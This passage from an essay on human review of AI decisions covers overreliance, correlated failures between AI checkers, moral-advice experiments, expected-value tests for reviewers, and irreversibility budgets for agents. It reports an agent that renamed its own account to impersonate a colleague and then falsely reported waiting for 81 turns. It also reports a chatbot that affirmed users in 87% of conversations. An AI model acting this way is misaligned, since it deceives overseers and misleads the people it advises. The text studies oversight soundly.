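If seeing the AI's answer pulls people towards its mistakes, one remedy is to hide it until they have formed their own view. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before relying on help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing an explanation alone. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which suggests that staff may resist them.

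In the heart-sound trial, one group of physicians also made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve their performance, and in the final stage they got 52% correct, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Each group was only part of a sample of 48, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the trial does not support the idea that judging first helps everywhere.

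The two results are compatible, because judging first can only protect a judgement that was good to begin with. The physicians who judged first may have started with wrong answers, since the evidence in that stage was contradictory, or they may have abandoned right ones when the AI disagreed. Training or better evidence would help with wrong answers, but abandoning right ones is a problem with how people handle disagreement. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the person's own view, and that experts in high-stakes work spend considerable time resolving such conflicts. A reviewer with a long queue can easily save that time by accepting the advice.

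Ghanem predicts that the coincident-failure ratio will be higher when people see the AI's verdict before recording their own, but nobody has tested this directly. Good evidence on remedies for bias is also scarce. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies without bringing together evidence of whether they work.

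Recording reviewers' judgements before they see the AI's advice shows an assessor how often they are right without help and what they do when the AI disagrees, even where it does not improve accuracy. Suppose reviewers disagree with the AI on 100 cases, and audits later show that they were right on 40 of them. If they switched to the AI's answer in 38 of those 40, they had the knowledge to decide but did not use it. If instead they were right on only two of the 100, they had little ability to check the advice, and their independent first answers did little to safeguard the decision.

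### Whether a second AI can do the checking

A second AI can read every case without getting tired, which solves the volume problem from the previous section. Whether it also solves the verifiability problem depends on its coincident-failure ratio with the first AI. In the evidence so far, that ratio is often well above 1.

Ghanem collects several results on whether different AI models fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models, write 48 versions of one program, and found that many versions failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds. In a larger study of 224 programming problems and 12 models, Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have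 if the models had failed independently. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A difference in vendor is therefore weak evidence that two models fail independently, because vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base model.

AI checkers, like people, can overlook evidence in front of them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record held evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but none of the responses removed the error. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed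 its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch each other's mistakes. An AI model did the annotation, although the researchers compared its findings with human labels where they could. They think independent AI judges told to read the neglected evidence could catch most of these errors. This proposal is reasonable, but they did not test it.

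A second AI can also decide when to withhold the first AI's advice, as Wang, Ding and colleagues propose for the MRI task. In a simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that this could make people with AI help more accurate than people alone. Withholding helped more when the person was better at the task than the AI, and showing all the advice was preferable when the AI was better. With this design, the person really does decide the withheld cases, as long as they have time to do so from scratch. But they see only the advice that the second AI lets through, and may trust it more because it has passed a check.

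Where a deterministic test exists, it is usually a better second checker than another AI. The benefits office can use simple arithmetic to confirm that four payslips add up to the figure in the summary. It can save the AI reviewer for questions that fixed rules can't cover, such as whether a landlord's letter contradicts the claim. It can then measure the ratio on those questions before counting that reviewer as an independent check.

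### What the human still has to verify

All these checkers compare the AI's work with some standard, and none of them can tell whether the standard is right. Ghanem gives the example of a mathematical proof that an operating system's core does what its specification requires. The proof is independent of the programmers' intuitions, but it holds only relative to the specification and to assumptions about the hardware. If the specification permits something harmful, the proof will confirm that the system permits it. In the benefits office, software can prove that a claimant's household income is over the limit under the rules as written. Somebody still has to judge whether "household" includes a partner who moved out last week. Ghanem gives that authority to whoever owns the requirement, because that person is entitled to say what the system is for, and not because they are less likely to be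 mistaken. (Where the standard is itself a moral question, there may be no agreed answer to check against.)

The person also has to verify that the information the checkers used is accurate and complete. A recalculation from payslips gives the wrong result if a payslip is missing, and two AI systems that read the same incomplete file will agree with each other. The clerk can telephone the employer or ask the claimant, which provides the independent measurement in the second row of the table. This check is useful even when nobody intends to deceive, but it matters more when somebody does.

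Finally, the person needs to know what the checks left out. One participant in the coding experiment told Dissanayake and colleagues, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, tested that, and found the defect. A screen that shows the clerk a green tick for "income verified" should therefore also list what nobody has verified, such as the claimant's address or the date of the separation. The clerk can then spend the six minutes on those points, and an assessor can ask whether the clerk has any means of checking each one.

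## Moral advice, where there is no answer key

A clerk can check a claimant's income against a payslip, but no document settles what somebody ought to do. Suppose a benefits office has overpaid a mother of two by £2,000 because she did not report that her partner had moved back in. She says she was afraid of him. An officer must decide whether to recover the money, and an AI system advises writing off the debt. Since nobody has a list of right answers to such cases, the office can't work out how often the AI is wrong or how many of its errors the officer misses. The officer can still check much of the advice by breaking it into parts and examining each one.

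### Which parts a person can check

| Part of the advice | In the overpayment case | How the officer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premises | Repayment would leave the family unable to pay the rent | Compare the bank statements with the tenancy agreement |
| Consistency with stated values | The office's policy puts more weight on fault than on the size of the debt | Read the advice against the policy |
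| Consistency across cases | Last month the office made a man repay a similar sum | Look up past decisions and compare the reasons |
| The weighing | The family's hardship matters more than fairness to claimants who did repay | No outside test |

The factual premises need the same checks as any other factual advice. Consistency checks can show that something is wrong without showing what. If the man had to repay and the mother does not, the office may have been too harsh with him or may now be too lenient with her. Consistency also doesn't show that decisions are right, since an office that recovers every debt from everybody is consistent. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) add in *AI Moral Enhancement* that some inconsistency is right, because killing in self-defence breaks the rule against killing but deserves a different judgement from killing for gain. To decide whether two cases are alike,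 the officer has to judge whether the mother's fear of her partner is a relevant difference, and that is already part of the weighing.

The officer can also test whether the AI gives the same moral advice when a question is reworded. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. When they varied the wording, it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. If the AI's advice changes in this way, the officer has no reason to prefer one answer to the other. Even if the advice is consistent, it may still be bad.

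### An adviser that applies the user's own standards

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose software that takes a person's moral criteria, gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that best fits them. Someone who cares about animals might use it to choose a restaurant, and someone who cares about the environment might use it to find out which bin to use. Few people could state a moral theory, so users would answer questions about what they think is right in various situations, and the software would derive rules from their answers.

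The artificial adviser is modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the matter, feels no distorting emotion and is always consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, but the artificial adviser's verdict on what you ought to do depends on your principles.

The design helps most with keeping decisions consistent with the officer's stated values, because the software compares each option with criteria that the officer supplied and can inspect. It helps with the facts only if it shows the records it used. The weighing is the weak point, because users would judge the advice by the same criteria that produced it. Giubilini and Savulescu admit this, but they expect some recommendations to feel wrong and so make users think again. For example, a utilitarian, who wants to maximise everyone's well-being,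 might learn that this means giving most of their income to charity, and then settle on a smaller share or give up utilitarianism. But a recommendation that feels right won't prompt users to reflect, even if their criteria are bad.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that the user is too passive. The user can accept a recommendation without understanding how it follows from their values, and may decide little better than before if the software stops working. People are often reluctant to revise their values, and a reliable machine that works from those values may make them more reluctant. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values change and are often not explicit, so a stored set may not match what the person now believes. Volkman and Gabriels discuss Klincewicz's criticism that users who enter the wrong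 values may become more consistently wrong.

Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of experts choose "moral filters" to guard against the worst cases. These filters might stop the software from advising anyone to kill or steal. Experts could also supply whole sets of principles, such as a Catholic set for people who want to follow Catholic teaching but are unsure what it requires. In both cases, the experts do some of the weighing in advance, much as the benefits manager did with the rule for claims under £100.

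### An assistant that only asks questions

Lara and Deckers want the user to propose an answer, the software to question it, and the user to make the final decision. The software would check factual claims, clarify concepts, find faults in the logic, compare the answer with established ethical positions and common opinion, warn of conditions such as tiredness that impair judgement, and advise on how to carry out the decision.

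In the overpayment case, the software might ask what the officer means by "fault", whether the bank statements support the claim of hardship, and why last month's decision went the other way. These questions cover the facts and both kinds of consistency. The software makes no recommendation, so the officer has to weigh the case. An officer with six minutes per claim could not have such a conversation about each one, so the design suits a small number of serious decisions.

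Lara and Deckers concede that people who reason better may still not act on their conclusions, because of strong emotions or a weak will, but they hope that good arguments will gradually change people's motives. Volkman and Gabriels think the design is on the right track but leaves out the way moral views have improved in the past, through people arguing with one another. They propose several AI conversation partners, each trained in a tradition such as Stoicism or Buddhism, so that the user hears rival points of view.

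An assistant can also steer decisions through the questions it asks. If it asked "why?" whenever the officer wrote off a debt, but never when the officer recovered one, it would favour recovery without giving a verdict. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent such bias, but they also expect their assistant to influence people more than human advisers do. An assessor should therefore read a sample of the conversations to see which answers the software challenges.

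Both designs began as philosophical proposals, and neither paper tests its design on users. Developers have since started to build such systems. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, for example, describes one that combines several language models. But most of the evidence about users comes from ordinary chatbots or chatbots that researchers instructed to take a side.

### How far AI advice moves people

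Krügel and colleagues showed 1,851 Americans ChatGPT's contradictory answers and asked them about the trolley problem. In one version, pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. The analysis covered only the 767 participants who correctly identified the advice and its source. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% thought it right to push the stranger when the advice favoured it, compared with 25% when the advice opposed it. Advice attributed to a human "moral advisor" had much the same effect. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without any advice.

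People might reasonably change their minds after reading a good argument, so *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) tested whether the advice worked as well without one. Among participants whom ChatGPT advised to push the stranger, 70% thought it right when the advice came with an argument and 77% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The participants were therefore probably not responding to reasons, at least in this dilemma.

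Later experiments found similar effects, with limits. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did, but did not affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments on whether people go along with a group that is plainly wrong. Its 165 participants saw answers to moral dilemmas that contradicted accepted norms. An AI that explained its choices swayed them about as much as a human majority did.

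Conversations with an AI can still affect people's moral judgements weeks later. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave one version of the language model GPT-4o rule-based principles and another utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the two versions a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each group moved towards the principles of its own AI. Straight after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they leaned towards rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they leaned towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants made every final judgement themselves, but this did not protect how they weighed rules and consequences from the AI's influence.

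In a second study with 274 Americans, people who talked to the rule-based version leaned more towards rules. The analysis linked that change to less support for policies the AI had not discussed with them, such as compulsory vaccination.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 participants, mostly young adults in Hong Kong, rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above five and for strictness about acts they had rated below five. Among the 26 people who received both treatments, the harsh ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and the mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes remained two weeks later. The sample is small. Ratings that drifted towards the middle by chance would also look like persuasion in this design, although Teng and colleagues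 report extra analyses that rule this out.

The newest experiment used real money and found no statistically significant effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. On average, people gave £25.80 after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after discussing it with another person, and £30.40 with no discussion. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers, so it could have missed a small effect.

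People rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but it affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone. When the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the user's point of view.

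The experiments that shifted people's judgements used advice that took a definite side, and the answers cost participants nothing. The donation study changed both conditions, so it can't show which change explains its different result. A system set up to favour recovery may change how an officer weighs debts in general, while an ordinary chatbot may repeat the officer's first thought with better arguments. Officers can make this less likely by describing the case without revealing which way they lean.

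An assessor can't plant a known error in a moral case, but can reverse the advice. Two groups of officers would get the same past cases with the same facts. One group would see a recommendation to write off each debt and the other a recommendation to recover it, both without reasons. A large gap between the groups' decisions would mean that the officers are relying heavily on the recommendation instead of weighing the facts themselves. In the bridge dilemma experiment, the gap was 38 percentage points. Asking the officers whether the advice influenced them would reveal much less. In that experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

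### Whether a person should defer to a better moral judge

Perhaps the officer should let the AI do the weighing, if it is better at it. Giubilini and Savulescu, who do not go that far, describe people as poor moral judges by their own standards. People miss relevant information, and racist intuitions can distort the judgements even of those committed to equality. The argument for deferring has four premises:

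1. The AI's moral judgements are right more often than the person's.
2. The person has good reason to believe this.
3. When the two disagree, the more reliable judge is more likely to be right.
4. Nothing else about the decision matters more than choosing the option most likely to be right.

If all four are true, the person should follow the AI whenever they disagree.

The premise about disagreement holds for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose that in 100 cases the AI is right in 90, the officer is right in 80, and they disagree in 14. The AI must then be right in 12 of those 14 and the officer in two. An officer who always deferred would make 10 mistakes instead of 20. To make fewer than 10, the officer would have to overrule the AI in at least one of those two cases and wrongly overrule it in fewer others.

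**Nobody can verify that the AI is better.** No real office could produce the figures of 90 and 80, because nobody could mark the decisions right or wrong. Volkman and Gabriels argue that people can't know whether a machine gives the right moral answers unless they already know those answers. Studies that compare advice don't show which advice is right. In the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people judged whether GPT-4's advice was more useful than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes a newspaper column on ethical dilemmas, but useful advice can be wrong. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that developers can put it into a machine, and that these assumptions still need examination.

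This reply defeats the claim that the person has good reason to believe the AI is better. It does not show that the AI is worse, and nobody can verify that the officer is better. Partial evidence is still possible. An AI that gets more facts right and contradicts itself less often deserves some trust on facts and consistency, and one that defended slavery would be disqualified. But good results on facts and easy cases are weak evidence of how well it weighs hardship against fairness.

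Lara and Deckers go further and doubt that a computer can make moral judgements at all, partly because it lacks emotional sensitivity and partly because it relies on parameters people set in advance. The second reason fits today's language models poorly, since they respond to situations no programmer foresaw. Volkman and Gabriels accept that an AI may one day learn moral thinking, but still oppose letting it think for people.

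**Understanding matters as well as being right.** Philosophers have long argued about moral testimony, which means believing something is right or wrong because somebody else says so. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), a standard work on the subject, Alison Hills argues that adults have strong reasons not to defer even to moral experts. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath argue that people who defer do not grasp the reasons for what they do, so their actions lack moral worth even when they are right.

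*testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding. But it denies that this makes relying on testimony bad, or that people would understand more by ignoring a reliable source. The objection also concerns the officer's moral achievement, which matters little to the mother if the officer understands the reasons and still decides wrongly. A person with a reliable adviser has a strong reason to listen when a mistake would harm someone else.

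The case for understanding is stronger over many decisions than in a single one. Lara and Deckers cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's warning of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral decisions to machines lose confidence in making their own. Volkman and Gabriels point out that if people's moral skills fade, nobody will be left to notice the machine's errors. These are reasons to keep officers in practice even if the AI is better today, but they do not require officers to decide every case unaided.

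**Some decisions need a person who can answer for them.** When the office recovers the money, the mother can demand reasons, contest them and complain about the person responsible. A hospital ethics committee owes a family much the same. Other people may still hold someone responsible for a decision even if that person deferred to an AI. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) studied whether people punish selfishness less when the selfish person was following advice. According to Maier and colleagues' summary, the source of the advice affected how responsible the person seemed, but not how much others would pay to punish them.

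Accountability is a reason for the office to name someone, but it does not show that this person must weigh the considerations themselves. An official could defer to the AI and take responsibility for that choice, as a manager does for a rule. That would be honest if the office told claimants, though the mother would get an explanation of the policy when she had asked about her own case. If the office instead names the officer as the decider, the officer must be able to explain how they weighed the case. An assessor can ask, with the screen switched off, why the mother should keep the money when last month's claimant had to repay. An officer who can only say that the system recommended it did not make the moral part of the decision.

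## Stakes and reversibility: what a mistake costs and whether it can be undone

An officer is able to decide an overpayment case if they have time to read the file, can check the facts and can explain how they weighed them. The office must still settle whether the decision is worth an hour of the officer's time and whether the officer must decide before the AI system acts. Both answers depend on stakes, meaning the size of the harm if the decision is wrong, and reversibility, meaning whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action. Neither makes a person more able to judge, so a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds is a nominal decider whether the claims are for $20 or $200,000.

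### What a reviewer is worth

A reviewer who catches mistakes also makes some, by overturning advice that was right. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to weigh the two effects when choosing between a person and a machine for detecting failures. Its inputs are how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how common failures are, and what right and wrong decisions cost or gain. The same reasoning gives a test for adding a human reviewer to an AI system:

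value of review per case = *e* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *M* − *R*

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the AI's advice is wrong, *c* is the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and *L* is the loss each correction prevents. In the second term, *f* is the share of right advice the reviewer wrongly overturns, and *M* is the loss from each of those reversals. *R* is the loss from the review itself, including any delay.

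In an invented example, an insurer's AI system is wrong in 2% of cases, and each wrong outcome costs $10,000. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves 2% × 50% × $10,000, or $100 a case. If the reviewer also overturns 1% of the correct recommendations, the insurer loses 98% × 1% × $10,000, or $98 a case. The net saving is $2 a case, enough to pay for two minutes of review at $60 an hour.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice overturned | Value per case before the cost of review |
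|---|---|---|---|
| Reads closely and rarely overreacts | 90% | 0.1% | $170.20 |
| The reviewer above | 50% | 1% | $2 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Refuses one case in twenty at random | 5% | 5% | −$480 |

The reviewer who approves everything neither prevents nor causes losses, so the insurer only wastes their salary. The reviewer who refuses at random is far worse, although their acceptance rate looks good.

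When both kinds of mistake cost the same, a reviewer helps only if *c* ÷ *f* is greater than (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. If the AI's advice is wrong 2% of the time (*e* = 0.02), the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the AI improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely, and the same reviewer who added $2 a case at the 2% error rate now loses $49 a case.

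Raising the stakes doesn't solve the problem with that reviewer. If every wrong outcome costs $1 million instead of $10,000, the reviewer adds $200 a case when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and loses $4,900 a case when it is wrong 1% of the time. High stakes make it worth paying for a good reviewer, but they also increase the losses a poor one causes.

The two mistakes often have different costs, so an assessor should estimate them separately. For example, if releasing a fraudulent transfer loses a bank $10,000 and holding an honest one costs $50 in staff time and annoyance, the reviewer who catches half the errors and overturns 1% of the right advice saves the bank an average of about $99.50 a case.

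The loss *L* should also be the loss from the errors that reviewers catch, which may be smaller than the ones they miss. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an organisation should put an AI system to use, illustrates this with an invented agent. An automatic limit cuts the share of the agent's failures that cause harm from 80% to 1%, but the average harm from those failures rises from 60 to 70 units because the ones that still get through are larger. The method counts human oversight as having no benefit until someone has measured it with seeded errors at a realistic workload, including how often reviewers reject good advice. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether organisations that follow the method make better decisions, but both requirements follow from the arithmetic.

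A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million adds only $100 to the average loss per case, yet a single such loss could bankrupt a small insurer. Srivastava would also have the organisation describe a severe but plausible scenario and ask whether it could survive, which doesn't require a probability. Some harms, such as a loss of dignity, have no sensible price, so the office can count mistakes instead. In 10,000 of the insurer's cases, the $2 reviewer prevents 100 wrong decisions and causes 98.

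### Why an irreversible act is worth delaying

The expected-value test shows whether a review is worth having. Whether the review should come before the act depends on what the organisation could learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in the same year, studied this problem in economics. The standard example is a government deciding whether to turn a forest into farmland. It knows roughly what the crops will be worth but not what the forest is worth. It can keep the forest now and clear it later, but it can't undo the clearing. Economists call the value of waiting to learn more before committing quasi-option value, and a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves it out.

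In an invented example, an AI agent proposes to delete customer records that look like duplicates. There is a 90% chance that they are. Deleting them gains the company 10 if they are duplicates and loses it 40 if they aren't. The company loses 1 if it waits for an employee to find out.

| Option | If the records are duplicates (90%) | If they are not (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now, for good | 10 | −40 | 5 |
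| Wait, then delete only if they are duplicates | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Delete now, and restore them for 2 if it was a mistake | 10 | −2 | 8.8 |

If nobody can restore the records, waiting is better than deleting now, and would remain so at any waiting cost below 4. If the company can restore them for 2, it does better to delete now and review afterwards, provided the total cost of a mistake, including any harm done before somebody notices it, is less than 10.

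Waiting before an irreversible deletion helps only if the employee actually checks the records and can find out whether they are duplicates. If the employee catches only half of the bad deletions, waiting is worth 6. If the employee clicks "approve" without looking, it is worth 4, which is less than deleting immediately. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about forests, that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the uncertainty.

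Economists still argue about how far the result extends. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, say that the 1974 papers established it for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that grow in proportion to the amount invested. Later writers found that it could fail when people choose how much to invest and the benefits are not proportional. The three reply that the real exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. An approval is usually all or nothing, since the agent either deletes the records or does not, so most reviews are among the settled cases.

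The effect may also be small. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. Few such estimates exist, and none concerns AI. Still, an organisation that has never worked out how much harm a mistake would do should probably do that first.

Waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD's example is climate policy, where a government that delays may avoid wasting money it can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent. Likewise, a surgeon who waits for another scan may lose the chance to operate. An assessor should therefore ask how reversible both acting and waiting are. Holding a suspicious bank transfer is a safe default because the bank can release the money an hour later, but it's less safe if the money is a house deposit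 and the sale closes at noon.

### Four classes of action

Srivastava sorts the actions an AI agent can take into four classes and lets each organisation choose the class at which it starts to require human approval. The examples and last column in the table below come from applying the value of waiting to the benefits office.

| Class | Meaning | Example | When a person should review it |
|---|---|---|---|
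| R0 | No effect outside the system | Drafts a letter | Before anyone uses the draft |
| R1 | The system can reverse it automatically | Moves a claim to another queue | Afterwards, perhaps by checking a sample |
| R2 | Reversing it takes effort or compensation | Pays a claim that the office may have to recover | Beforehand if the sum is large, otherwise soon afterwards |
| R3 | Nobody can reverse it | Emails a claimant's new address to a violent former partner | Beforehand |

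Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A clerk's approval of the email may reduce the chance of a mistake, but it does not make one easier to undo. They distinguish writing a draft or a pending record, which is easy to reverse, from making a payment or a final submission, which may take a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. An agent that prepares the payment and leaves it pending does most of the same work through a safer kind of action.

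An action's class can also change over time. A transfer that the bank can recall until midnight is R1 or R2 in the afternoon and R3 the next morning. A one-day undo period is useless if reviewers are three days behind. The office also needs some way to discover mistakes while it can still reverse them.

Reversibility and stakes are separate, and combining them carelessly causes problems. Srivastava applies the strictest rules to any harm that is either severe or irreversible. These rules would cover a slightly clumsy email that an agent sends to a customer, since nobody can unsend it. Requiring approval for every such email would bring back approval fatigue and leave staff with less attention for the email with the address in it. The strictest rules make more sense for harms that look minor but might turn out to be serious.

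### When undoing the action does not undo the harm

The classes are hardest to apply when somebody can reverse the action but not its effects. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs one way and so any loss is in a sense irreversible. The OECD notes that a cleared forest can grow back as a secondary forest that looks similar but has a different ecology. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, offers a more practical definition, in which an effect is reversible to the extent that it would fade by itself or that people could reverse it if they tried. An assessor can apply this definition by listing everyone the action affects and asking what reversing the action would restore for each of them.

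Suppose an agent moves a folder of medical records to a public web page, and an administrator moves it back an hour later. Anyone who copied the records still has them. In an invented example of an agent that handles refunds, Srivastava classes showing one customer's account data to another as irreversible but only moderately severe, and an unauthorised refund as partly reversible. The assessor should judge reversibility by the copies that may exist, not by how easily the administrator can move the folder back.

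An office that wrongly stops a benefit can pay the arrears later, but the payment won't bring back the family's home if their landlord has already evicted them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each correction costs the office £20 and that one claimant in 50 loses their home first, a harm the office values at £15,000. The average mistake then costs £320. An office that records only its own costs would count £20 and conclude that there was no hurry to review stopped payments. The risk of eviction also sets a deadline, because the mistake is cheap to correct until the rent falls due and grows more expensive every week after that.

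Damage to a reputation is even harder to undo. If the AI system wrongly marks a claimant as a suspected fraudster and the office deletes the mark the next day, the damage depends on who saw it. If only one clerk did, the office can correct the mistake almost completely. If the mark went to the police, a bank and an employer, the office can write to all three, but it can't know whom they told or whether they still believe it. Some of this harm may fade, but the office has no reliable way to speed that up. A suspicion is easier to undo when it has been recorded but not shared, so a person should review the mark before it leaves the office.

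### A budget for many small steps

Reviewing every R3 action still misses harm that builds up through many small actions. Srivastava calculates that if each of 100 independent actions has a 1% chance of causing harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The effects may also add up to something nobody approved. An agent that emails one supplier about a possible contract commits the company to little, but once it has emailed 40 suppliers, booked meetings and shared draft prices, withdrawing may be very awkward.

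Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, a framework for military AI agents, proposes an irreversibility budget. Each action *a* receives a score ι(*a*) between 0 and 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The score depends on whether the change can be reversed, how much it affects and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. The agent keeps a running total:

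budget used after *t* actions = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ)

When the total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. It must also show its planned steps and how much of the budget they would use, so the person can see where the sequence is heading.

A group of agents also needs a shared budget, because agents that each stay within their own limits can still do great damage together. In Sahoo's scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25. The group therefore has to stop when the drones have used an average of just over 3 each, even though their individual budgets add up to 40.

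A budget can also reduce the number of interruptions. Suppose an office agent takes 200 actions a day, of which 150 score 0, 45 score 0.02 and five score 0.3 (invented figures). The total is 2.4, so a budget of 0.8 would stop the agent about three times a day, compared with 200 times if the user checked every action. Reviewing the whole sequence for ten minutes at each stop would take the user about 30 minutes a day, while 200 half-minute checks would take 100.

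Sahoo says the measures still need calibrating. The scores also have a deeper problem, because adding them treats very different actions as equivalent. Fifty minor actions at 0.1 use the same budget as five weapon releases, and an agent with a budget of 5 could transmit all five releases before this rule stopped it. A budget should therefore supplement individual approval of R3 actions, not replace it. The person who renews the budget must also be able to judge what the agent has done with it. If they see only a message that the budget has run out and a button to refill it, they become a nominal decider for the whole sequence.

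### Whether high stakes always require a human

Many people would say that this arithmetic is beside the point, and that a machine should never make a decision that could kill someone or ruin a life. Law and policy often lean the same way. Safin and Balta say that compliance rules require more human involvement as the consequences of an action grow.

The expected-value test is weakest where the stakes are highest, because rare disasters leave little data. By the calculation in *R-BED*, a system must pass 299 independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes 2,995 trials. A system whose failures could kill hundreds of people might need a failure rate thousands of times lower, which no realistic number of trials could demonstrate. An organisation that relies on its estimate of *e*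 in such a case may be badly wrong.

But a human reviewer helps only by catching the failure, and the highest-stakes decisions often leave the least time to do so, as they did for the Patriot crew and the pilots at Überlingen. Uncertainty about the machine's error rate is a reason to limit what the machine can do, for example by letting it warn but not fire, because that uncertainty doesn't give the reviewer more time or better information.

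The objection is much stronger when there is time to decide. Recovering a debt, refusing parole and withdrawing a patient's treatment are grave decisions, but they usually allow days or weeks, and waiting does little harm compared with a mistake. The people affected may also be owed a person who can explain and answer for the decision, as the mother in the overpayment case is, even if the expected-value test comes out slightly against having a reviewer.

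High-stakes decisions require human judgement at some point. When there is too little time for a review, people have to exercise that judgement earlier, when they set the machine's limits or decide not to use it.

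## Adversarial pressure: deception of the decider and competition from faster rivals

The benefits manager's rule for claims under £100 is safe only while fraudsters don't know about it. Once one learns that the AI system pays small claims without review, claims for £99 will start to arrive. Estimates of error rates and losses usually assume that nobody is deliberately submitting cases that the office will get wrong.

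Adversarial pressure comes from opponents who mislead the decider or take advantage of the time spent deciding. A fraudster misleads, while a rival firm or an enemy army can benefit from acting faster, without deceiving anyone. The decider needs better information to resist deception, and some way to take enough time despite faster rivals.

### Opponents who choose the cases

In the invented office with a coincident-failure ratio of 3, 6% of all claims and 30% of unusual ones ended with an uncaught error. A fraudster who sends only unusual claims could therefore succeed five times as often as one would expect from the office's audit. If the fraudster can try again under a new name after each refusal, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody connects them.

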